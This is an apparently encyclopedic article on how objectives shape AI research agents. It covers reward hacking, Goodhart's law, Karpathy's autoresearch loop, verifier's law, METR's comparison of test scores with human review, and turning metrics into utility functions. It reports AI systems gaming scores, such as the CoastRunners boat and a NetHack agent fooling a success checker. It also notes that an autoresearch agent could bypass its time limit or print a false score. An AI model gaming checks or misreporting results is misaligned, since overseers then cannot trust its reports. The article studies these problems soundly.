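# Whether an AI's objective limits it, and how measurable results become a utility function

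## What it means for an objective to limit an AI

In artificial intelligence, an objective states what a system should maximise or minimise, precisely enough to compare any two outcomes. In most machine learning, engineers choose a quantity, such as the share of photographs that a program labels correctly, and an algorithm adjusts the program until the quantity stops improving. Machine learning research produces similar quantities, such as the loss (a measure of a model's prediction error), the running time of a piece of code, and the score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). A research agent is an AI system that takes one of these numbers as its objective and does the research itself, proposing changes, running experiments and reading the results with little human help. People disagree about whether the objective would limit such an agent, and they often mean different things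 by the question.

### The boat race and its vocabulary

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that a high-scoring agent would also finish the race, and put the game into an internal benchmark. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 per cent higher than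 human players.

Circling can earn more points than racing properly if play lasts long enough. Suppose, for simplicity, that every target is worth *p* points, that a boat which races properly collects *C* points and then stops earning, and that one lap of the lagoon hits three targets and takes *T* seconds. After *H* seconds of circling, the boat has 3*pH*/*T* points, which exceeds *C* once *H* is greater than *CT*/(3*p*). The result depends on the track's layout as well as the scoring rules. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that the agent would probably not have circled forever if the track had had no lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere.

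The true goal is what the people who set the objective want, whether or not they can measure it. In CoastRunners, they wanted the boat to finish quickly and ahead of the others. A metric is a number computed from a system's output, such as the game score or the finishing time. A metric becomes a proxy when an optimiser works on it instead of the true goal because it is easy to measure, as the score was. The reward is the number a learning system receives during training, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the system's behaviour. In CoastRunners, the points served as the reward, and the objective was to collect as many as possible.

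A utility function assigns each outcome a single number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. OpenAI's objective in the boat race amounts to the function *U*(run) = points. A utility function for the true goal would have to rank every finished race above every unfinished one, however many targets the boat hit. It would also have to specify how many seconds of delay a better placing is worth, which players never need to decide.

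An optimiser is any process that searches for options that score high on an objective, such as a loop that tries one setting after another, a training algorithm or an agent. In the boat race, the training algorithm was an optimiser, since it strengthened whatever behaviour earned points. It is harder to tell whether the trained boat was also an optimiser, steering to raise its score, because a boat that had only learned to circle would have looked the same from outside.

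Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the score stood for. Google DeepMind (2020) traced the boat's reward hacking to reward shaping, which rewards an agent for steps towards a goal so that it learns faster. These extra rewards can change which behaviour is best, unless they have a mathematical form known as potential-based. A reward for each metre gained towards the finish, with an equal penalty for each metre lost, has that form, and a boat that circled back to its starting point would receive no net reward from it.

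### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in organisms and machines), warned in *Science* that a machine may pursue its programmed purpose at the expense of what its owners want. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) imagines an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. It also imagines a machine that learns military strategy from war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation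 of it". On his argument, a misstated purpose is most dangerous when the machine acts faster than its owners can notice and correct the error.

Wiener also argued against the popular reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. His counterexample was IBM's checkers program. A simple game program gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program reviews its past games and changes the weights to fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, checkers programs that learned this way were clearly better than the people who had programmed them.

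Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* preserves the core of his reply. He argued that a machine has no will, that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in unless it malfunctions, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. The phrase they disputed contains more than one claim, so both men could cite the same program as evidence, Samuel because it only ever played to win at checkers and Wiener because it outplayed its author.

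### Goals, means and skills

One claim is about whether an AI keeps the goal its makers gave it. The boat seems to have kept its goal, since throughout it pursued points, which OpenAI had told it to collect. But "goal" can mean more than one thing. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on LessWrong, separates target states, the states of the world that an agent's actions aim at, from success metrics, the magnitude by which the agent registers whether a state is valuable. In CoastRunners, the lagoon would be a target state and the points a success metric. An agent might keep its metric while its target states change as it finds better tricks. It might also keep heading for a familiar place after going there no longer raises the metric. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is true, greater intelligence would not by itself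 correct a poor goal.

An AI can also keep its goal but pursue it in a way its makers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues recount how researchers used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, as the physicists had hoped, but it did so with magnetic coils intended for another purpose, and the mechanical strain might eventually have broken the machine. The physicists asked the researchers not to use the strategy again, so the researchers removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it.

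Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases like the tokamak from cases like the boat race, where the score itself was at fault, but they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. The physicists had always wanted an undamaged reactor, so one could equally say that the objective left out part of the true goal. The distinction still helps in choosing a repair, because a faulty score calls for a new reward, while an unwanted method usually calls for changing what the system can reach or do.

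A narrow objective did not cap how good DeepMind's Go programs became at the game. AlphaGo was trained only to win at Go. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, move 37 of the second game broke the conventions of human play and helped AlphaGo win. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which human players now study. The narrow objective may well have limited what else these programs could do, since agents that learn from scratch usually struggle to generalise beyond a single task.

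A poorly chosen objective can limit an AI's skill even at the task it is trained on. In the dungeon game NetHack, players win by fetching an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back to the surface, but researchers commonly train agents on the game score. Many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. A high score required much less skill than winning, so the agents didn't learn what they would have needed to win. Winning at Go, by contrast, requires everything a player can learn about the game. The comparison is less clear for systems built on large language models, because they have broad skills before anyone sets them a narrow objective.

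### The argument from measurable research

An AI's objective matters more in AI research because that research produces more AI. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM lecture, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) predicted that people would put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. He expected such machines to design all later ones, but he declined to guess what principles they would use.

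The early part of that process has already begun. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports from a July 2025 expert workshop that leading AI companies were already using their own best models to help build better ones, with most of the benefit in engineering, especially coding. The participants disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off.

A research agent needs an aim that somebody can compute, but "serving human beings" is not a number. The case for concern starts from this problem and has five steps, each of which has met an objection or is open to one.

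1. Research tasks in machine learning are measurable. Toner and colleagues separate engineering tasks, such as fixing bugs and finding efficiency gains, from scientific ones, such as choosing among ideas and interpreting unexpected results, and good judgement about ideas has no obvious score.

2. What is measurable can be made an objective. Success may be easy to detect and yet too rare to learn from, a difficulty that Dharna and colleagues find both in winning NetHack and in steering a research project to a breakthrough.

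3. A capable optimiser pushes that objective hard. Training on a reward need not produce a system that pursues the reward, and *Reward is not enough*, another LessWrong essay, argues that a desire for the reward signal itself is possible but not inevitable.

4. The objective is only a proxy for the true goal. For some tasks the gap is tiny or absent, since a win is the whole point of a game of Go, and a program that gives the same answers in half the time is exactly what its users asked for.

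5. The result can therefore depart from the true goal. Science has checks that lie outside any one score, among them replication, mathematical proof and experiment, and these may expose a hollow result before anyone relies on it.

The third step is a matter of degree. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search favours high scores. One measure of it is the number of candidates the search tries. The conclusion relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. The law has exceptions. The paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that when an agent has a finite set of behaviours to choose from, there are always some non-trivial pairs of proxy and true reward that no agent can hack.

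The argument assumes that an AI keeps pursuing its objective. Someone who says that a research agent will only ever do what its objective specifies has therefore accepted the argument's third step, and has given no reason to think that the objective was specified correctly. The argument would not apply to an AI that abandoned its objective, but such an AI would raise a separate worry, because its makers would no longer know what it was pursuing.

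We can't tell from these anecdotes how often the conclusion comes true. OpenAI acknowledged in the boat-race post that easily measured proxies often work well. Dharna and colleagues chose their cases for being surprising, so the collection shows that reward hacking occurs in many kinds of system, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

The same collection contains mixed evidence on whether more capable systems exploit flaws in their objectives more often. One team trained NetHack agents with a reward that used a language model's assessment of progress in the game, and set them the task of finding a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, far better than earlier methods. It had learned to stay on the first level and eat a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random. When a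 monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program that checked for success counted the task as complete. Earlier, weaker algorithms had never found this method.

In a contrasting case, a Minecraft agent discovered a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory and triggered the reward for crafting it, although the item couldn't be used to make anything else. The agent stalled before it could make a pickaxe. A version first trained on recordings of the opening minutes of human play avoided the glitch. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent can make real tools often enough, the larger rewards they lead to outweigh the shortcut. Greater skill helped in Minecraft because the objective eventually rewarded the real item more than the glitched one, whereas the NetHack checker rewarded real and fake results equally.

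## Choosing a research task that can be scored

Machine learning research suits an optimiser better than most sciences do because its experiments run on computers, anyone with the code can repeat them, and most of them produce a number. Researchers have long organised the field around such numbers. A team that proposes a new method usually reports its score on a benchmark that other teams have used, so readers can compare quite different methods directly and notice gains of a fraction of a per cent. Human judges are slower, cost more and disagree with each other, so researchers who take up a new problem often begin by devising a metric for it.

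ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, shows how well this can work. Researchers spent years raising scores on it, although few of them cared much about sorting photographs. The score was a good proxy for a long time because methods that did well on ImageNet tended to do well elsewhere, sometimes even on text and speech.

### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this pattern into a prediction. He starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. At the other extreme, anyone can invent a diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how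 verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Checking at scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
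5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when training can take many steps and each step carries a lot of information. Checks that are fast and can be run on many solutions at once make many steps possible. A noisy check wastes some of those steps, and a check that only passes or fails gives no guidance to a system that always fails. Most benchmarks use pass-or-fail problems, but averaging the results over many problems produces a graded score.

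Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose programs, an automatic check scores them, and the search continues from the better ones. One problem of this kind is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one, which meets all five conditions. A common worry in machine learning is that a system will do well on the problems it practised on and badly on new ones. This worry applies to a recipe for training models, because people want to use it on models other than the one in the experiment, but not to an open geometry problem, whose answer doesn't need to work on any other problem.

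Preparation can make a task easier to verify. Checking a stranger's code by reading it is tedious, but a thorough set of tests, once written, can check each later attempt in seconds. An answer key makes grading a mathematics competition quick in the same way. Much of the work of turning research into an objective is this kind of preparation.

The evidence for the law is the history of benchmarks. Most proposed benchmarks were easy to verify, and according to Wei, AI has so far solved them. He also observes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have had difficulty becoming popular. The history is therefore good evidence about verifiable tasks, but we can learn little from it about how fast AI improves at other tasks.

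### Karpathy's autoresearch

*autoresearch*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), is a small research agent built around a single score. A coding agent works overnight on one graphics processor (GPU), trying to improve the training of a small language model. The project has three main files. A person writes program.md, which contains the agent's instructions in ordinary English. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model and the code that trains it. Neither the person nor the agent changes prepare.py, which prepares the data and contains the evaluation.

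The agent then repeats a short cycle:

1. It makes a change to train.py. Everything in the file is open to it, including the model's architecture, its size and the training algorithm.
2. It trains the model for five minutes of clock time, not counting start-up.
3. The evaluation measures how well the trained model predicts validation text, which is kept apart from the training text.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change and tries something else.

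The five-minute limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. It also makes the experiments comparable whatever the agent has changed. A larger model may learn more from each training step, but it will get through fewer steps in five minutes. However, a faster GPU fits more training into the same time, so Karpathy warns that people with different hardware can't compare their scores.

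The score is validation bits per byte, and lower is better. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct guess costs little. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats into bits. The loss per token depends on how finely the text is cut up, since a long chunk is harder to guess than a short one. Dividing by the average length of a token in bytes corrects for this:

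bits per byte = (nats per token) / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

A model with a loss of 3.0 nats per token, on text where the average token is 4.5 bytes long, scores 3.0 / (0.693 × 4.5), or about 0.96 bits per byte. Since a byte holds eight bits, an ideal compression program that used the model's predictions could shrink the text to about 12 per cent of its size. A second model with a loss of 2.8 nats per token and an average token of 4.0 bytes has a lower loss per token, but it scores about 1.01 bits per byte, which is worse. An agent that was trying to lower the loss per token, and was free to change the tokens, could do so just by cutting the text into smaller pieces.

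Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, an article in Fortune, that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, during which it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11 per cent faster. The gains therefore carried over to a larger model, though that model was still fairly small and the figures are Karpathy's own. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19 per cent gain after 37 experiments on a model trained on company data.

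The agent has some control over how it is evaluated. Low notes in a walkthrough of the code that train.py imports the time limit, stops training when time is up and calls the evaluation function. The agent is not allowed to edit the evaluation function, but it edits the code that runs it and prints the result, so the division into files would not by itself stop an agent from ignoring the clock or printing a false number. Karpathy kept the agent to one file partly so that a person could review its changes. Over hundreds of experiments, the search can also favour changes that happen to suit the validation text. The model never trains on that text, but the agent sees the resulting score after every experiment and uses it to choose its next step.

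Karpathy generalised from the project, claiming in a post that Kahn quotes that a swarm of agents could optimise any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy, such as the result of training a smaller network. Allowing proxies greatly widens the claim, because most of what a company cares about is hard to measure directly, but much of it has a proxy that is easier to measure. The search is then useful only to the extent that the proxy tracks what the company cares about.

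Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have long used to search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. The critics are right that the score and the rule for keeping changes are old, but his agent can try a much wider range of things, including more unintended ways to raise the score.

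### Five research tasks compared

Wei's conditions let us say more exactly which parts of AI research could become an agent's objective. The table applies them to five tasks. The first is writing a faster kernel, a small GPU program that performs one basic operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The last is judging an alignment argument, an argument that an AI system will do what people want.

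| Task | Objective truth | Time for one check | Checks at scale | Noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel | Same output in less time | Seconds | Many at once | Low, with repeated timing | Yes |
| Lower loss | Clear for a fixed text and budget | Minutes for a small model, weeks for a large one | As many as there are GPUs | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Higher benchmark score | Clear if the tests are sound | Seconds to hours | Many at once | Moderate | By averaging over problems |
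| Choosing a research direction | Experts disagree | Months or years | Few | High | Only roughly |
| Judging an alignment argument | Experts disagree | Hours to read, perhaps years to test | As many as there are expert readers | High | Only roughly |

Kernels come closest to Wei's ideal, though someone must still choose the allowed rounding error and the test inputs. Lowering loss does well on all of Wei's criteria except speed. Each check in Autoresearch takes five minutes, while Wei asks for a few seconds, and the training runs that companies most want to improve take far longer. Using a small model speeds up the check, but the score then measures something slightly different from what the company wants.

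A benchmark score depends on human judgment even when a program computes it, because people wrote the tests. OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise* that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict because they were written to validate one specific change.

Choosing a research direction fails nearly every condition. Nobody learns whether a direction was good until someone has followed it, and even then a good idea may have failed because it was poorly executed. The nearest thing to an official score is peer review, which is noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had two separate committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected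 about half of the accepted papers.

Alignment arguments are even harder to score, because they usually make claims about situations nobody has tested. Some problems in alignment research can be scored, such as the one Anthropic gave its automated alignment researchers, but solving them doesn't settle whether a general argument is sound.

### Taste and unlisted work

Daniel Paleka's *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) gives the main reason to doubt that all AI research can be scored. He argues that a large project contains a lot of "dark matter", work that doesn't fit neatly into any category of task. It also depends on taste and on having ideas, and nobody really knows how to train an AI for those. AI companies could try to apply reinforcement learning to the whole process, from the idea through the code and the experiment to the result, but evidence about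 which ideas are good is sparse and arrives long after the idea.

Autoresearch produces about 100 results in a night. If a single team needs six months to find out whether a research direction was worth following, it would need roughly 50 years to get as many. Many teams could work in parallel, but each would need its own researchers and computers.

Paleka thinks a model with poor taste could still speed up the people who choose the research directions. He lists jobs that take up much of a researcher's time and that companies could train models to do now, including turning instructions into code, running experiments and fixing minor faults, looking for bugs, and flagging experiments that go wrong. He thinks there are clear ways to produce many scored examples for each job. Companies could also record what their own researchers type and train a model to imitate them, which requires no score.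 If he is right, the lack of a score for good ideas limits what a research agent can take as its objective much more than it limits the pace of AI progress.

### When checking is harder than producing

Another objection is to the belief that checking work is generally easier than doing it. A counterexample from computer science is the problem of whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since an empty program will do, but no general method can correctly determine for every possible program whether it halts.

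The belief that checking an answer is easier than finding one draws its appeal from problems such as equations and passwords, where a proposed answer is easy to check. These examples were easy to check to begin with, so they don't show that checking is easier in general. People also tend to delegate this sort of work, because they can tell whether they got what they paid for, so everyday experience makes it seem more typical than it is.

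When a result is hard to verify, people who set tasks for a research agent can insist on evidence in a form they can check. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously finish, or ask for a proof that it does. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that a given large number is the product of exactly two primes is very hard. It becomes easy if whoever made the number also supplies the two factors.

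The reply works less well for claims about every possible case. If an AI points out a security hole in a program, a programmer can confirm it by using the hole to break in. But the claim that a program has no security holes covers everything an attacker might try. An AI reviewer could report holes until it found no more, and the programmer still wouldn't know whether any were left. Similarly, testing a faster kernel on 10,000 inputs shows only that it works on those inputs. That is good enough for most uses, because the inputs people care about resemble the ones they tested. People can't assume such a resemblance when an alignment argument concerns a system that might behave differently once it is more capable or has more freedom. Checking the argument is even harder if the system that produced it has some reason to hide the argument's weak points.

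### Code that passes its tests

Software is the part of AI research where automatic scores have the best reputation. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared those scores with human judgement on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had already written a solution and tests for each task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, attempted the tasks without seeing the tests. METR excluded several attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online.

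The agent's code passed all the tests 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could be merged into the project without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own for major parts of the new code, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had a fault in its main function that the original tests had missed.

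METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a test-passing submission up to standard. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so the agent's work was useful even though it was incomplete. The estimates are rough, the two projects have unusually high standards, and METR used a fairly basic agent.

METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), dealt with several of these weaknesses. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that uses automatic tests to score solutions to real software problems. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of the human-written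 changes.

METR used this figure to allow for the reviewers' inconsistency. For example, if reviewers accepted 34 per cent of a model's changes, METR counted that as 50 per cent, because 34 is half of 68. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the original problem.

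METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review, and that better instructions might have removed many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Automatic scores showed some sign of rising faster than acceptance rates, but this largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available when released.

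The comparison still matters for anyone who wants to use a test score as an objective, because the tests covered only part of what the maintainers wanted. An agent optimised to pass them would have had no reason to supply the rest. Some of the missing requirements would be easy to add, since programs that check formatting already exist. Readability is harder to score, and human review is noisy, since the reviewers rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted.

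### Open-ended research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research without a score to improve. They obtained the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so that an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resembles what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 in model credits, plus GPU time and full internet access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

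They rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The engineering, however, had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. People intervened to fix a bug in the software that ran the agent, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

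The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. The one studying personas had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals that might have revealed a change in the data, found they didn't work, and decided to write a paper with a negative conclusion. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, objected that the failure of a few signals was no evidence that all such signals would fail. Both agents finished with more than half their credit unspent.

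The agents had a sort of score, because they could send drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool.

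Research quality might still become a trainable objective if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad. A company could then train agents using the reviewers' verdicts as the reward. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Even a good reviewer would become a proxy for research quality once agents trained against it, and they might learn to write papers that convince the reviewer without being good research.

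The study found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with more appealing claims and dropped them when the experiments didn't support them. Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, produced similar failures.

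It is harder to say how much these failures matter for the speed of AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much work at the leading AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much is improving well-specified metrics. If most of it is improving metrics, agents with poor research judgement could still do much of it.

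## Combining measurements into a utility function

A loss or a benchmark score measures one property of a result, but people who want a better way to train a model usually care about several. They want the model to predict text well, and they also want to train it quickly, cheaply and on the machines they own. To choose between two results, an optimiser needs a rule for how much of one property to give up for another. Scalarisation is the engineering term for combining several measurements into one number.

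### Putting a price on an hour

Suppose three recipes train the same small language model. Recipe A reaches 0.98 bits per byte (lower is better) in 4 hours, recipe B reaches 0.96 in 7 hours, and recipe C reaches 0.95 in 12 hours. Before a search can choose among them, someone has to decide which quantities count, what units and weights to use, and which quantities should be hard limits.

This utility function includes only prediction and time. It could also include memory, electricity and the variation between repeated runs, but adding a quantity that rises and falls with one already included counts the same thing twice. For example, electricity use grows with running time, so a function that includes both may penalise slow recipes more than its author intended.

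Units also need care. As in autoresearch, times are comparable only on the same hardware. Some teams try to avoid choosing units by rescaling each measurement so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, then weighting the measurements equally. This determines how many bits per byte an hour is worth without anyone choosing that value. Among A, B and C, the scores span 0.03 bits per byte and the times span 8 hours, so an hour is worth 0.03/8, or 0.00375 bits per byte, and B wins. Now add a recipe that takes 28 hours to reach 0.96, which is B's score in four times the time. Nobody would use it, but it widens the span of times to 24 hours, so an hour is worth only 0.00125 bits per byte, and C wins instead of B.

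It is better to state the price openly:

*U* = −(bits per byte) − *w* × (hours)

The weight *w* is how many bits per byte one hour is worth. With *w* = 0.005, an extra hour is worth spending if it lowers the score by more than 0.005. Someone who switched from hours to minutes would have to divide *w* by 60, or the penalty for time would become sixty times as large.

| Recipe | Bits per byte | Hours | *U* at *w* = 0.01 | *U* at *w* = 0.005 | *U* at *w* = 0.001 |
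|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 4 | **−1.020** | −1.000 | −0.984 |
| B | 0.96 | 7 | −1.030 | **−0.995** | −0.967 |
| C | 0.95 | 12 | −1.070 | −1.010 | **−0.962** |

The measurements are the same in all three columns, but a different recipe scores highest in each. B improves on A by 0.02 but takes three more hours, so A scores highest when *w* is above about 0.0067. C improves on B by 0.01 but takes five more hours, so C scores highest when *w* is below 0.002. B scores highest when *w* is between those two values.

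The right weight depends on what else people could do with the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates this with a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can buy a dialysis machine for $100,000 and save three lives, pay $1 million for one boy's liver transplant, or spend $10,000 on teaching nurses hygiene and save an expected 100 lives. If he pays for the transplant but not the training, he could save more people by moving the money. As long as he never misses a chance to save more lives with the same money, an observer can describe his choices with one consistent price per life, even though he doesn't care about money and may never have thought of a price. The description is only approximate when an option is too large for his remaining budget.

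GPU hours work the same way. Suppose a team has a fixed number of hours and wants the lowest total loss across several models. If it spends five hours to lower one model's loss by 0.01 but refuses to spend two hours to do the same for another, it could reach a lower total loss with the same hours. It should therefore use the same *w* for every model.

A team can also treat a quantity as a hard constraint, a limit that every acceptable option must meet. Autoresearch's five-minute limit is one, so Karpathy never had to say what a minute is worth. When an agent tries to speed up a kernel, correct output is the constraint and running time is the quantity to improve. A constraint suits a requirement that people wouldn't trade away, such as fitting in the available memory. It suits a preference less well, because a recipe that runs a minute over the limit ranks below every recipe that meets it,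 even very poor ones.

### A recipe that no weight selects

Suppose someone finds a fourth recipe, D, which reaches 0.9575 bits per byte in 9 hours. A and B are faster than D but score worse, and C scores better but takes longer. No other recipe beats D on both score and time, so D is Pareto optimal, but no value of *w* selects it.

D improves on B by 0.0025 but takes two more hours, so it beats B only if *w* is below 0.00125. D is worse than C by 0.0075 but takes three fewer hours, so it beats C only if *w* is above 0.0025. No value of *w* meets both conditions, so D can't beat both B and C.

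A graph with hours on the horizontal axis and bits per byte on the vertical axis shows why. Points with the same *U* lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, and a larger *w* makes the line steeper. The recipe with the highest *U* is on the lowest such line that touches any recipe. The straight line from B to C passes through 0.956 at 9 hours, slightly below D, so whatever the value of *w*, at least one of B and C has a higher *U* than D.

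This is the right answer for some purposes. A team that trains many models could use B for 60 per cent of them and C for the rest, averaging 9 hours and 0.956 bits per byte, which beats D. But a team that needs one model by tomorrow morning has to choose a single recipe, and if it has 10 hours, D is the best one available.

An instruction to minimise bits per byte within 10 hours selects D, because the limit rules out C and D has the best remaining score. Any limit from 9 hours up to just under 12 gives the same result. A penalty that rises with time also selects D. If each of the first ten hours subtracts 0.001 from the score and each later hour subtracts 0.01, D scores −0.9665, B −0.967, C −0.980 and A −0.984. The constant penalty per hour was the problem, so a different utility function can fix it. A research agent that tries only constant penalties would never report D.

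No choice of *w* helps with a property that nobody measured. Suppose two versions of recipe B have identical scores and times, but one produces a model that will repeat private emails from its training text if a user asks in the right way. At *w* = 0.005, both versions get −0.995, so *U* ranks them equally. If the leaky version trained in 6.9 hours instead of 7, it would get −0.9945 and rank higher. The people who wrote *U* might have accepted several more hours of training to avoid the leak, but they left it out of the formula, so *U* gives it a weight of zero. A search can therefore pick the leaky version by accident, and researchers have also proved a theorem on when further optimisation will sacrifice such omitted properties.

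### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far each recipe has had a known result. Research seldom offers that, because a change to the training code may help or may ruin the run. Decision theorists call a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each a lottery. In 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved when a person's preferences over lotteries amount to maximising the average of some utility function. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four axioms, which apply to any lotteries *X*, *Y* and *Z*:

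- Completeness: the person prefers *X* to *Y*, prefers *Y* to *X*, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the person likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, then they like *X* at least as much as *Z*.
- Independence: mixing *X* and *Y* with the same chance of *Z* doesn't change which of the two the person prefers. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
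- Continuity: if *X* is at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* at least as good as *Z*, some mixture of *X* and *Z* is exactly as good as *Y*.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* with two properties. The person weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its *u* is at least as high, and the *u* of a lottery is the average of the *u* of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

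*u*(lottery) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

Continuity lets us find the numbers. Suppose a researcher ranks C above B and B above A, taking score and time together. We can set *u*(C) = 1 and *u*(A) = 0, then ask the researcher what chance of C, with A otherwise, would be as good as getting B for certain. If the answer is 80 per cent, then *u*(B) = 0.8.

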